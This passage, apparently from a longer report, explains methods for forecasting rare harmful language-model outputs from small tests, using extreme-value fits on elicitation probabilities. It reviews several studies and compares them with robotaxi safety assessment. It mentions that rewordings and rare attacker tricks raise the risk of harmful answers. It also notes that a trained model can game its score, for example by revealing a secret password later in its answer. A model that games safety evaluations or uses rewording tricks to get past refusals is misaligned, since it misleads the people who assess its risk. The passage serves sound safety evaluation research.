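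Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a request. For one request, a rewording with nearly the same meaning raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. To turn these estimates into a harm rate, a developer has to know how users phrase their requests and has to trust the AI model that judges which answers are harmful.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

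*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, describes how to use a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. The method starts from each test query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a randomly generated answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses two queries, an ordinary test can't distinguish them, even if p is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a trillion for the other, which makes the first much more likely to cause a failure.

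They then convert each probability to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.6, 1 in 100 has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.4. The score has no upper limit, so extending a trend in the score can never produce a probability above 1.

Next, they look at the fraction S of queries that exceed each score. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of S often follows a nearly straight line:

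log S = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n scores above the point where S equals 1/n, so they forecast the highest score among n queries as −(log n + b)/a.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through a probability of 1 in a million at the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 at the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then adds 0.41 to the highest score.

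| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

If the model answered each of the 1,000 test queries once, all the answers would probably be harmless. The forecast is that a million queries would include one that elicits the behaviour about once in every 15 attempts. The line also gives the fraction of queries above any chosen danger level. Combined with the test results, it gives the chance that at least one answer in a deployment will be harmful.

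Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

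The average error in forecasting the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A developer can't tell beforehand whether its own forecast will be that far off.

In most tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because the model can calculate this in a single step. Many other answers would be just as harmful. In a smaller trial, they sampled answers repeatedly and counted any that contained a key term. Three quarters of the time, they correctly forecast whether the worst query's probability of producing such an answer would exceed 50%.

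The tested models date from 2024, and no deployment was more than a thousand times the size of its test. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, but real users may ask different things, and attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

### Later tests of the forecast

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. These models were openly available and much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the behaviour was mild, so the size of the errors may not be the same for serious misuse.

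They trace the errors to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the true tail is curved, a straight-line fit can make the forecast too high or too low. The forecast is too low when deployment includes a rare kind of query that the test happened to miss, much as importance sampling fails when the simulator leaves out a situation.

This can easily happen with the test and deployment sizes that Jones and colleagues used. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 uses an especially effective trick. A test of 900 queries has a 91% chance of containing no such query, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain nine on average. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries and provide no information about the trick.

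Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its risks are easier to forecast. They repeatedly divide the prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They caution that a model can learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer, so they recommend checks not used in training.

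Angell and colleagues improve the forecast's input by estimating the probability that the model gives any harmful answer, rather than the probability that it gives one fixed sentence. Using 30% of 7,725 requests, they closely predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given level of risk. But all the requests were rewordings of the same 309 originals and were split at random, so the 30% probably included close variants of the riskiest requests in the 70%. A new kind of attack would be harder to predict.

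### What the methods add to a small first stage

| Method | First robotaxi stage | First stage of an AI release | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate events | Hard braking, minor contacts, shadow-mode errors | Flagged answers, minor misbehaviour by agents | The share that turns serious is known and still applies |
| Simulation and importance sampling | Dangerous scenes the cars have not yet met | Replayed conversations, answers from an unsafe version of the model | The simulation includes every important case |
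| Extreme-value forecast | Could use how close each encounter came to a crash | The highest elicitation probabilities among early users' queries | The tail stays straight and the stage includes every important kind of query |

In 50,000 test miles, a robotaxi with the human crash rate would have only 0.19 injury crashes on average, so even injury crashes are too rare to serve as a surrogate. Hard braking is frequent enough, and its best use at this stage may be to check the simulator. If an accurate simulator predicts 100 hard stops over that distance, the real number would usually fall between 80 and 120. If the cars made 150, the engineers would know that the simulator misrepresents the traffic or the car, and they should not rely on its crash estimates either. A match would give the assessor some reason for more confidence before the next stage, though hard stops don't test how well the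 simulator models crashes.

An AI developer can check its predictions much faster. Williams and colleagues forecast misbehaviour by having a new model answer old conversations. When a rate changed by at least half, they correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The worst error was a factor of 21, but would have been a factor of about 2.5 without the differences between the simulation and the real service.

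A small release runs in the real service, so it can quickly reveal such forecast errors. The least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking". It implied 0.3 cases in a first release of 20,000 answers, but the developer would have found about seven.

For harms too rare to appear in a first stage, the developer could use an extreme-value forecast. Early users' queries are a better basis for it than computer-generated ones, although early users may differ from later ones. The beta with 5,000 users described earlier would provide about 129,000 messages in a week. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the sample, which here would be 129 million messages. ChatGPT users sent that many every 71 minutes in mid-2025. The forecast would also cover only harmful answers, so the developer would still need to know what share of them lead to injury.
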